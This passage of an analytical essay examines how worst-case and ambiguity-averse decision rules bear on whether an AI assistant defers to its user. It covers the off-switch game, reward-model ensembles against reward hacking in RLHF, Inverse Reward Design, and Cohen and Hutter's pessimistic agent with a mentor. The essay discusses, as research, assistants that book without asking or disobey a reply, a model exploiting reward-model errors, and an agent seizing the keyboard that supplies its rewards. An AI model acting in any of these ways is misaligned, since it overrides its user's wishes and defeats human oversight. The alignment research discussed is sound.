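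Both reasons apply in the coin example. If the reply takes effect automatically, the worst possibility is that the software always reverses the reply. The room is then booked only when Alice doesn't want it, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (−40) = −20. If the assistant may ignore the reply, waiting is worth 0, because the assistant expects to stay off after hearing the reply. Booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant books without asking in either case.

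In the original off-switch game, a maxmin assistant has no reason to disobey Alice's answer, however wide its range was before she gave it. If Alice is rational, her yes rules out every case in which the booking is bad for her, and her no rules out every case in which it is good. Ambiguity aversion alone therefore can't support Neth's first argument in that game. The argument requires some doubt about what Alice's answer means, or an agent that may update badly. An automatic reply protects Alice from bad updating, but not from software that might reverse her answer.

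### Is it irrational not to listen?

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) count refusing free information among several absurd results of treating ambiguity aversion as rational. Their examples use a larger version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, but the argument works equally well with his, in which only the share of red balls is known. As before, a maxmin player values a bet on "black or yellow" at 67 and a bet on "red or yellow" at 33. Suppose yellow wins whatever she does, and she must choose whether red or black wins as well. Before the draw, she prefers black.

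She may first ask whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the probability of red could be anything from one third to one, and the probability of black anything from zero to two thirds, so she now prefers red. Judged before she asks, this leaves her with the bet on "red or yellow", worth 33 instead of 67. If she foresees the switch, she will pay not to be told. If she doesn't, she may plan to choose black, pay a small fee for the information, and then switch to red. She ends up paying a fee for the bet on "red or yellow", which she could have had without one.

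Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. The player makes a plan and later prefers to abandon it, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened. Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose that a choice is rational if the person would still stand by it after someone explained its implications. They think a statistician who chose not to look at the data should be embarrassed. They also reject the comparison with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes to stop himself smoking later. Unlike the smoker, who can't reason away his craving, the player can change how she thinks about the urn.

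Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the player declines to ask because this lets her carry out the plan she prefers, not because she dislikes information. The value of that commitment can exceed the value of the information. If she could bind herself to a plan, information could never hurt her, because she could plan to ignore it. He sees no reason to call her irrational if she has thought about her preferences and still holds them.

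He also changes the example so that information would help. In this version, a player who doesn't ask must choose between a bet on black alone and a bet on "red or yellow", and the better of these is worth 33. If she asks, she can also collect on yellow and bet on black otherwise, a plan worth 67. But once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she will choose red. Because she can't commit to black, asking is also worth only 33, and she gains nothing from the information.

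Siniscalchi's title refers to three properties that a theory of choice can't fully combine: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, consequentialism (a decision depends only on what can still happen), and dynamic consistency. Keeping both consequentialism and dynamic consistency would require Savage's rule that a change common to both options shouldn't affect a preference, and Ellsberg's choices violate that rule.

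Siniscalchi's diagnosis seems right, and it weakens the charge that ambiguity-averse people are irrational. It is less helpful to anyone who wants an assistant to defer. In the coin example, the assistant's best plan is to book the room whatever the reply, which is worth 10, while the plan to follow the reply is worth −20. In the example with *p* between 0.85 and 0.95, the best plan is again to book regardless, which is worth 45. If both assistants could commit to these plans, they would be willing to hear Alice's reply, but only because it could no longer change what they do.

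Economists have also proposed changing how an agent updates so that it keeps its plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up consequentialism and let the agent discard the distributions that would make it abandon its plan. In the coin example, the assistant would have to discard every *a* below 0.4 after a yes and every *a* above 0.6 after a no. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such an agent changes its beliefs to fit its plan instead of the evidence. The assistant's plan would also determine how much it believed Alice when she said no.

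### Sets that keep a plan consistent

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting the set of distributions. Their agent evaluates a plan backwards from its end, taking the worst case at each step over what it might learn next. They prove that an agent that always uses maxmin expected utility is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and its set of distributions is rectangular.

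A rectangular set contains every combination of the agent's beliefs about the next piece of news with its beliefs about what would follow from that news. If under one distribution in the set Alice will probably say no, and under another she is always right when she says no, the set must also contain a distribution under which both are true. An agent with such a set is never worse off for hearing free information, because it can plan to ignore the information and will keep to that plan.

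The assistant that puts *p* between 0.85 and 0.95 and *e* at no more than 0.2 gives at most a 0.29 probability to hearing a no, in the case where Alice makes many mistakes. It also considers the possibility that she never makes any, so that a no proves she doesn't want the room. A rectangular set must combine these cases and allow a 0.29 chance of a no that is certainly correct. This lowers the minimum probability that Alice wants the room from 0.85 to 0.68, and the worst-case value of booking at once from 45 to 28. Waiting is still worth 39.6, so the assistant asks Alice and follows her answer.

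The same method gives a less welcome result in the coin example, where the assistant would no longer believe that the coin was fair. Booking is certainly bad after a reported yes if the software always reverses Alice's answer, and after a reported no if the software is always right. No single value of *a* makes both true, but a rectangular set has to include a distribution in which both are. Under that distribution, booking is bad whatever the software reports, so booking at once is worth −40. The assistant would be willing to hear the answer, because it would stay off with or without it.

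Epstein and Schneider find a similar problem in Ellsberg's urn. If they enlarge the player's set of beliefs enough to keep her choices consistent after she learns whether the ball is yellow, she no longer prefers the bet on "black or yellow" to the one on "red or yellow". They conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases but natural in many others, especially where people form beliefs about one period at a time. For example, people in Ilut and Schneider's model of business cycles fear, in each period, the lowest plausible average for the next period's productivity.

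The constraint form of robust control doesn't automatically have this protection. Epstein and Schneider point out that a set defined by its relative entropy from a benchmark is not rectangular. Hansen and Sargent's method of updating such sets guarantees consistency only when the agent compares other plans with the plan it chose at the start. Epstein and Schneider's remedy is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular, as in the two hotel examples.

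A set can be rectangular for one question and not for another. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the usual set for Ellsberg's urn leads to inconsistency if the player learns whether the ball is yellow, but not if she learns whether it is red. They object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't leave out the questions that lead to inconsistency. A set that works when Alice can say only yes or no might fail if the assistant could also ask her whether the hotel is quiet. A designer who relied on Epstein and Schneider's approach would have to know in advance which questions the assistant could ask.

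## What changes when the worst case is taken over objectives?

The maxmin assistant in the hotel example can guard against mistakes about what Alice wants because the example treats her taste as a fact about the world. The same treatment works for any unknown objective, so robust control can also apply to an agent that knows how the world works but not what it should want. The difficulty is that such an agent has to compare levels of reward across objectives, which a central bank that doubts only its model never has to do.

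### The objective as a hidden fact

Let *R*(*a*, *i*) be the reward for act *a* if objective number *i* is the right one. An agent with a complete list of the possible objectives knows the function *R* and is unsure only of *i*. It can treat *i* as a hidden feature of the world, as a central bank treats the strength of its instrument, and apply maxmin expected utility to a set of distributions over *i*. If that set contains every possible distribution, the value of an act is its lowest reward under any objective on the list.

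Hansen and Sargent's framework allows this. Their unknown parameter can affect the prize a decision yields as well as the odds of each outcome, while the value of each prize stays fixed. They also allow the parameter to stay hidden forever, whereas many decision theorists want unknowns that someone could eventually verify. A permanently hidden parameter fits Alice's tastes, because an assistant can observe what she says and does but never her utilities.

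AI researchers use the same translation with expected utility. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the agent sees everything about its surroundings except the reward function, which its designer reveals at some later time. If the designer has the same probability *p* of revealing it at every step, the agent should behave until then as if its reward in situation *s* were

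(1 − *p*)E[*R*(*s*)] + *p*E[*V*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the most the agent could achieve from *s* once it knew its objective. The second term gives it a reason not to push a crate into a corner from which it can't retrieve it, since its objective may turn out to involve the crate. But as the expected wait for the designer grows without limit, the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward. So this agent keeps its options open only because it expects to learn more. A maxmin agent avoids acts that do badly under any objective it takes seriously, even if nobody will ever correct it.

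### Distorted odds or distorted values

Someone who watched an agent's choices couldn't tell whether it had distorted the probabilities of the objectives or the rewards themselves, because only their product affects what it does. Suppose one assistant puts the probability that Alice wants the hotel at 0.3 and uses the usual values of 60 and −40. It values booking at

0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = 18 − 28 = −10.

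Another assistant accepts the benchmark probability of 0.6, but thinks a welcome room is worth only 30 to Alice and an unwelcome one costs her 70. It values booking at

0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 70 = 18 − 28 = −10.

One assistant is pessimistic about the probabilities and the other about the payoffs, but they always make the same choice between booking, staying off and waiting for Alice, whatever error rate they expect of her.

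The same is true for any benchmark *p* and any distorted distribution *q*, because

*q*(*i*)*R*(*a*, *i*) = *p*(*i*) × [*q*(*i*)/*p*(*i*)]*R*(*a*, *i*).

An opponent who makes objective *i* twice as likely therefore has the same effect as one who leaves its probability alone and doubles all its rewards. Further evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, since Bayes' rule multiplies both sides by the same number. A bet could separate them if its prize were worth the same whichever objective was right. Savage's theory gets definite probabilities from choices by assuming that prizes have this property. But such a prize is hard to name when the objective is in doubt. Even a sum of money might be worth more to Alice under one account of her tastes than under another.

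The translation is always possible as far as behaviour goes. Problems arise when the agent uses a worst-case rule, because that rule depends on more than the preferences each objective describes.

### Utilities have no natural zero

Suppose an agent must choose either A or B outright, and either *R*1 or *R*2 is the right reward function.

| Reward function | Act A | Act B |
|---|---|---|
| *R*1 | 10 | 0 |
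| *R*2 | −1 | 0 |
| *R*2 with 20 added | 19 | 20 |

With the original *R*2, the worst case is −1 for A and 0 for B, so a maxmin agent that considers every distribution picks B. Adding 20 to both values in *R*2 doesn't change the preference it describes, since B is still better than A by 1. But the worst cases are now 10 for A and 0 for B, so the agent picks A. An expected-utility agent that gives the two functions equal odds prefers A by 4.5 both times, because the added 20 raises the expected value of each act by 10.

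The maxmin agent's choice changes because the worst-case rule judges each act by the objective that gives it the lowest reward. Once *R*2 has the extra 20, *R*1 gives the lower reward for both acts, and *R*2 no longer matters. A bank that doubts only its model avoids this problem because it uses the same loss function under every model. Inflation two points above target is equally bad whether the interest rate has a strong effect or a weak one. Different objectives have no common level unless someone supplies one. In the hotel example, the assumption that staying off is worth 0 to Alice whatever her tastes supplied that level, and the assistant's choice changed when staying off could leave her stranded.

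The problem also arises in training language models. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer *y* to answer *z* is

1/(1 + exp(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))),

where *r* is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a model that adds 20 to every answer to a question fits the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that taking the minimum over several such models is then meaningless. They trained their models with a small extra penalty that pulls the total score of each pair of answers towards zero.

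### Baselines and regret

One remedy is to choose a baseline act *b* and judge every other act by *R*(*a*, *i*) − *R*(*b*, *i*), its gain over the baseline. Any constant added to an objective cancels out. Suppose A scores 10 more than B under *R*1 and 1 less under *R*2. If B is the baseline, A's worst case is −1, so the agent stays with B. If A is the baseline, B's worst case is −10, so the agent stays with A. An agent that considers every distribution over the objectives leaves its baseline only for an act that is at least as good under every objective on the list. This protects people if the baseline is safe, but the designer has to decide what counts as safe, and the agent may reject an act that offers a large gain because one unlikely objective rates that act slightly below the baseline.

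Minimax regret does not require choosing a baseline. An act's regret under an objective is how far it falls short of the best available act under that objective. The agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. Savage proposed this version of Wald's rule in 1951. Act A has a regret of 0 under *R*1 and 1 under *R*2, while B has a regret of 10 under *R*1 and 0 under *R*2. The agent picks A, with or without the added 20.

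However, regret depends on which acts are available. Suppose the agent could also choose C, which is worth −20 under *R*1 and 12 under the original *R*2. The largest regret is now 13 for A, 12 for B and 30 for C, so adding C makes the agent switch from A to B, even though it doesn't choose C.

Minimax regret can also be much less cautious than a maxmin rule. If the assistant in the hotel example can't ask Alice anything and considers every probability that she wants the room, booking could leave her 40 worse off, and staying off could deprive her of a gain of 60. An assistant using minimax regret would book, while a maxmin assistant with the same doubts would stay off.

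### A central bank unsure of its weights

Neither remedy determines how to compare a unit of reward under one objective with a unit under another. In macroeconomics, for example, when economists derive a central bank's loss function from household welfare, the weight on output relative to inflation depends on features of the economy such as how often firms change their prices. A bank that is unsure of those features is unsure of its objective as well as its model.

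Consider again the bank that faces inflation two points above target and can lower it by half a point for each point of output it gives up. If it gives up *g* points, its loss is

(2 − *g*/2)² + *λg*²,

where *λ* is the weight on output. The best choice is *g* = 4/(1 + 4*λ*), or 0.8 points if *λ* is 1. Now suppose *λ* could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A higher *λ* raises the loss from any sacrifice of output, so a bank that fears the worst plans for 1.5 and gives up only 0.57 points. This looks like attenuation, since the bank responds less to inflation.

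But the bank could just as well fix the weight on output at 1 and let the weight on inflation vary from two thirds to 2, which describes the same possible trade-offs between inflation and output. The worst case is now that inflation matters a great deal, and the bank gives up 1.33 points of output. The table shows how many points of output the bank would give up under three rules.

| Rule | Weight on inflation fixed at 1 | Weight on output fixed at 1 |
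|---|---|---|
| Average over the two extreme weights | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Worst case | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| Minimax regret | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Every rule depends on the choice of units, so averaging over objectives also involves arbitrary comparisons. The choice matters most for the worst-case rule, where it determines whether a bank unsure of the weights responds to inflation by more or less than 0.8 points, the response of a bank certain that *λ* is 1.

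### A robot that meets lava

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) applied a worst-case rule to a simulated robot that moves around a grid. Its designer wants it to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function with grass and dirt in mind and tests it on a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to cross a map where 5% of the squares are lava, which she forgot to penalise. A robot that maximises her reward function as written may drive through the lava.

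The researchers instead had the robot treat the written reward function as evidence about the true one. They assumed that a designer is more likely to write a function if following it on the training map earns a high true reward. That map contained no lava, so a true reward function that punishes lava and one that ignores it explain the designer's choice equally well, and the robot can't rule out either. It draws a sample of possible reward functions and looks for the path whose worst-case reward over the sample is highest. The worst-case rule is essential here because a robot that maximised expected reward would ignore the spread of the sample.

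This robot reliably avoided lava in simple versions of the task, where it had a separate signal for each kind of terrain. It also usually avoided lava when it had only raw measurements, but did worse when a classifier trained without examples of lava first sorted each square into one of the known terrain types.

The robot's behaviour depended on the baseline that the researchers valued at zero under every reward function. When the baseline was its starting position, the robot tended to stay there if it was very unsure. In their trials, the best baseline was the average of what the robot would have encountered on the training map, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to it. They also tried two versions of the worst case, one with a single bad reward function along the whole path and one with a different function possible at each step. The step-by-step version is more conservative,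 since it guards against combinations that no single reward function in the sample contains, much as the rectangular sets of Epstein and Schneider do. It was also much better at avoiding lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because their samples were small and contained few reward functions that gave low rewards for every kind of terrain.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. In a 2023 follow-up, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot subtracted the variance of a path's possible rewards from their average. While it was still unsure of the true reward function, it took very safe routes that earned much less.

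### Several reward models at once

Language models can exploit a flawed reward function, much as the robot drives through lava. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Past a certain point, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. One response is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat each as a possible objective.

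Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure the true quality of each answer. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest combined score. The ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when they had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data.

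All three rules brought gains of this size, so much of the benefit came from having five models rather than from pessimism. The worst-case rule had a narrower benefit when data were mislabelled, since quality eventually declined with the averaging rule but not with the other two. When Coste and colleagues trained the language model itself against the ensemble, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required making that last penalty 20 times larger, which made the answers noticeably worse.

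The variance penalty has a direct link to robust control. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution of possible rewards for each answer, and uses the kind of robust optimisation associated with Hansen and Sargent to turn that distribution into one effective reward. Under the multiplier formula, if the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance *s*², the effective reward is

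*m* − *s*²/(2*θ*),

where *θ* again measures confidence in the benchmark. Subtracting the variance is therefore what a robust decision maker of this type would do if its doubts were about the objective.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. They used real human preferences and varied the random seeds in both pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text, and the later training on preferences. In a summarisation task, the best of 64 answers beat the original model's answer 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that did not. These ensembles used the average score. Using the minimum instead worked less well overall, though it did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task.

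Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers written as lists to about half, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Taking the worst case over five reward models doesn't protect against overuse of lists when all five overrate them.

More recent theory points to the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if reward models make independent errors, a language model trained on the average of *n* of them approaches the quality it would reach with the true reward, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. If the reward models share a bias, adding more brings the language model closer to what is best under the biased reward. Disagreement within an ensemble also doesn't reliably show where the ensemble is wrong. *Evaluator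 Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments from 2022 by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its errors. They thought this was partly because all its members came from the same language model.

The worst-case rule has done better where researchers gave the members different data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, divided the preference data into separate parts and trained a version of the language model on each. Their method gives an answer a high probability only if every version does. To make the versions comparable, it measures each version's rewards relative to the average for answers in the data. Its answers beat those of the original Llama model 76.1% of the time, compared with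 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. With a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the other two rely on knowing how the answers in the data were produced, and here other language models had written them.

More pessimism didn't always improve the results. Two or three versions were enough, and with the two smaller models, adding more made the results worse because each version was trained on less data.

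Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the internal activity of a single reward model on typical answers, instead of using an ensemble. If the network predicts poorly on a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on two other sets as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a language model chose the best of 512 attempts.

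| Problems | Reward alone | Reward minus prediction error | Prediction error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The last column comes from a rule that ignores the reward and picks the answer that looks most typical. That rule nearly matched the combined rule on familiar problems and beat it on the other two sets, so most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the language model close to what it normally does.

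### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers often encourage this closeness by penalising a policy for departing from a reference policy, such as the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty amounts to taking a worst case over rewards, although it usually looks like only a way to keep training stable.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved this for a broad class of penalties. A policy that maximises reward minus the penalty also maximises reward, without the penalty, under the reward function that an opponent would choose. The opponent tries to lower the agent's reward but incurs a loss for moving away from the original reward function.

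Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out exactly what the opponent can do. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, and let *π*(*a*) and *π*₀(*a*) be the probabilities of act *a* under its own policy and the reference. The agent maximises

sum over *a* of *π*(*a*)*r*(*a*) − *cD*,

where *D* is the relative entropy of *π* with respect to *π*₀ and *c* is the weight on the penalty. In robust control, relative entropy limits how far the opponent can move the model. Here it limits how far the agent can move its own policy, while the opponent changes the rewards. The opponent may subtract an amount Δ(*a*) from the reward of each act, provided that

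sum over *a* of *π*₀(*a*)exp(Δ(*a*)/*c*) ≤ 1.

To see that the worst case equals the penalty, note that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Therefore

sum over *a* of *π*(*a*)[Δ(*a*)/*c* − log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*))] ≤ log[sum over *a* of *π*₀(*a*)exp(Δ(*a*)/*c*)] ≤ 0.

Rearranging this shows that the opponent can lower the agent's expected reward by at most *cD*. It reaches this limit by setting Δ(*a*) to *c* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)), which takes reward away from the acts that are more likely under *π* than under *π*₀.

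In an example from Brekelmans and colleagues, two acts have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, and the reference chooses each half the time. Without a penalty, the agent would always choose the better act, but with *c* = 1 it does so only 57% of the time. The opponent then lowers the reward of 1.1 by about 0.14 and raises the reward of 0.8 by about 0.16. Both acts are now worth 0.96, so the agent cannot gain by changing how often it chooses each.

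The opponent can't lower every reward at once, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the policy, and the reference policy serves as a baseline. The opponent can lower the reward of any one act *a* by at most *c* log(1/*π*₀(*a*)). This is 0.69*c* for an act that the reference policy takes half the time and 6.9*c* for one it takes once in a thousand. The agent is therefore best protected against mistakes about acts the reference policy rarely takes, and it avoids those acts unless their rewards are very high. It never takes an act to which the reference policy gives zero probability, however good it is. But a reward model may still mislead the agent if it overrates long answers by more than the opponent could correct.

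If an assistant's reference policy books a hotel like Alice's one time in ten, booking is worth 20 to her on average and *c* is also 20, the assistant will book 23% of the time. It stays fairly close to the reference policy, but it gains nothing from finding out whether she wants the room, because its calculation doesn't depend on her answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that a robot unsure of its reward function would need to ask its designer more questions, but their robot had no way to ask them. Barla and colleagues suggest that a language model might reply "I do not know" when versions trained on different data disagree, which would be passivity rather than deference. The penalty can even discourage deference, because if the reference policy has never asked Alice before booking, asking is unfamiliar and the assistant won't do it.

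## Can pessimism make an agent ask for help?

Pessimism made a simulated robot avoid lava, but the robot had nobody to ask for help. Other researchers have designed pessimistic agents that can ask. In some of these designs, pessimism leads the agent to ask, but only because the designer added a rule connecting the two.

### An agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any choice to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. After each action, the agent makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't know how its surroundings work, so it starts with a list of world-models and a probability for each. A world-model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent also assigns probabilities to mentor-models, which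 are policies the mentor might be following. It updates both sets of probabilities by Bayes' rule.

A policy's value in a world-model is a weighted average of the rewards it would earn there, with later rewards counting for less, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A number *β* sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, the agent selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds *β*. It judges each policy by its lowest value in these models and finds the policy whose lowest value is highest. *Y* is that policy's lowest value.

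The agent then draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value *X* that the mentor would achieve if both were correct. It also draws a positive random number *Z*, which could be spread evenly between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the next action if

*X* > *Y* + *Z*,

or if *Y* is 0. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Suppose Alice's assistant works this way, with a human travel agent as its mentor. Alice rates each trip from 0 to 1, and her rating is the assistant's reward. Suppose also, to keep the example short, that the assistant is sure what the travel agent would do and considers only three policies. The numbers in the table are invented.

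| World-model | Probability | Book her usual hotels | Book new hotels | Copy the travel agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With *β* at 0.95, the assistant keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.96. The worst cases are 0.4 for the usual hotels, 0.1 for new ones and 0.3 for copying the travel agent, so it plans to book a usual hotel and *Y* is 0.4. If it draws model A, *X* is 0.8, and it asks if *Z* is below 0.4, which has a probability of 20%. If it draws B, the probability is 10%. If it draws C or D, the travel agent would do worse than 0.4 and it doesn't ask. The overall probability of asking is

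0.60 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.145.

With *β* at 0.8, the assistant keeps only A and B. New hotels now have the highest worst-case value, 0.7, and the probability of asking falls to 3%. With *β* at 0.97, the assistant must also keep model D. Every policy is worth 0 under D, so *Y* is 0 and the assistant is certain to ask.

### Why it asks

More pessimism makes this assistant more likely to ask, and it can ask even when it has no reason to think the travel agent is better. Averaged over all four models, new hotels are worth 0.726 and the travel agent's policy 0.663, so an assistant that maximised expected value would book new hotels and gain nothing from handing over the choice.

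But worst-case choice alone would not produce this deference either. The agent defers because Cohen and Hutter designed their rule to compare a pessimistic estimate of the agent's own policy with an ordinary estimate of the mentor's. If the assistant also judged the travel agent by the worst case, 0.3, it would never ask. This holds for any numbers, as long as the mentor doesn't randomise. *Y* is the highest worst-case value of any policy, including the policy of doing exactly what the agent expects the mentor to do, so the mentor's worst case can't be higher than *Y*.

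Cohen and Hutter included a mentor because a pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so on its own it might never find out that an unfamiliar policy was safe and better. The mentor demonstrates such policies, and the agent can adopt them once it has seen enough.

The agent is also sure of its objective, which is to earn as much reward as it can. It observes its rewards, whereas the robot in an assistance game never observes the human's utility and has to infer it from her behaviour. Cohen and Hutter's agent can be unsure what causes its rewards, but it treats this as uncertainty about the world. In their informal example, people in Oxford type in the rewards. In one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied those people are. In another, it depends only on which keys someone presses, so the best policy is to seize the keyboard. An agent that maximised expected reward might try this to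 find out which model was right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both models and leaves the keyboard alone, because seizing it would earn little in the first. A robot in an assistance game would have no reason to seize it, because it would know that the typed number mattered only as evidence of what people want.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Cohen and Hutter's theorems assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models and the mentor's true policy is on its list of mentor-models. Both lists may be infinite, but they must be countable. The rewards the agent receives must stay above some positive number, so that *Y* is 0 only finitely often. They do not assume that situations repeat or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

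With probability one, the agent's own policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of asking falls to zero. As evidence accumulates, every world-model that keeps a lasting share of the agent's belief comes to predict correctly the results of the agent's usual behaviour. If the mentor still seemed better by some fixed margin, the agent would keep asking with at least some minimum probability. It would then see enough to predict the results of the mentor's policy too, and could follow that policy itself.

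The agent may keep asking for help indefinitely even if its probability of asking falls to zero. If the probability were 1/*t* at step *t*, for example, the expected number of questions would still grow without bound. The theorems also put no limit on how long the agent needs to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that the usual kind of limit is impossible in such general environments because an agent may fall into a trap it can never leave.

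The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however high *β* is, while an agent that only imitated the mentor would take it half the time.

The third result concerns safety. If *β* is close enough to 1, then for any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster, with high probability the agent won't cause it unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers need to know only roughly how much computation it would take to recognise the event, and to give the agent a list that includes every world-model up to a corresponding level of complexity. They don't have to define the event or be able to recognise it themselves.

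The proof uses a world-model that agrees with reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. The true model can lose probability, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/*c* of its starting value is at most 1/*c*. So a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never discard the zero-reward model. In that model, any policy that causes the event now is worth nothing. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, *Y* is 0 and it asks the mentor.

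If *w* is the probability that the agent gives to the zero-reward model at the start, the chance that the guarantee fails is at most

(1 − *β*)/*w*.

The guarantee may require extreme pessimism. If *w* is one in a million and the designers want a failure chance of at most 1%, 1 − *β* can be no more than one in a hundred million. An agent that pessimistic would have to take seriously a vast number of strange world-models, and might find at almost every step that all its policies were worth nothing. In an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen writes that it is not clear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe (michaelcohen, 2020).

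The guarantee is also narrower than it may seem. It applies to actions that cause an event immediately. Taking an action that will lead to a disaster years later is an event too, but recognising it may take far more computation than recognising the disaster itself, so it might exceed the complexity the designers allowed for. The protection ends once the event has happened, even if the mentor caused it by mistake. The agent is as reluctant to cause a harmless new event as a disastrous one if both are equally easy to recognise.

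Nobody could run the ideal agent, because it has to consider every world-model in an enormous class. michaelcohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. The imaginary opponent in robust control is similar, but it searches for models near a single benchmark.

### Deference fades but caution remains

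Cohen and Hutter's agent always keeps enough models to cover a fixed share of its belief. It asks less over time because those models come to agree about its usual behaviour and the mentor's. They may still disagree about actions nobody has tried, and in some of them a new action may still lead to zero reward for ever. So the agent can remain wary of new actions long after it has almost stopped asking about them, and by then passivity has largely replaced deference. After many years of booking for Alice, for example, the assistant might pass over an excellent new hotel without mentioning it to her or the travel agent.

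A robust decision maker that feared a set of models of fixed size would behave differently under the same rule for asking. In Hansen and Sargent's theory, data do not weaken the opponent, so the worst case stays below what the agent would expect if it trusted its benchmark. Suppose the gap between *X* and *Y* never falls below 0.1. With *Z* spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent would ask at 5% or more of steps indefinitely. If its designers recalculated detection error probabilities as data arrived and shrank the set accordingly, it would ask less and less. How long deference lasts therefore depends on how the designers let the set change, which the worst-case rule does not specify. In an assistance game, deference ends when the agent has learned what the human wants.

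### Asking to limit regret

A low worst-case value is a poor guide to whether a question is worth asking. When the assistant keeps model D, it hands the choice to the travel agent because every policy is worth nothing in that model, but the travel agent can't do any better there. Regret, the shortfall from the best available act, is a better guide.

If a policy's largest regret is *δ*, an agent following it would gain at most *δ* by learning the true reward function and switching to the best policy. The value of information therefore can't exceed *δ*, whatever the probabilities of the possible reward functions. In the original hotel example, booking can leave Alice at most 40 worse off than the best choice, so her answer can't be worth more than 40 to an assistant that would otherwise book. If the probability that she wants the room is 0.6, her answer is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16.

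Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use regret to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. Their agent knows how the world responds to its actions but has only a range for the reward of each action in each situation. It finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, then asks the user a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain reward is at least 5. That number is the midpoint of the reward's range, so either answer halves the range. The agent then recalculates, and stops when the maximum regret is low enough.

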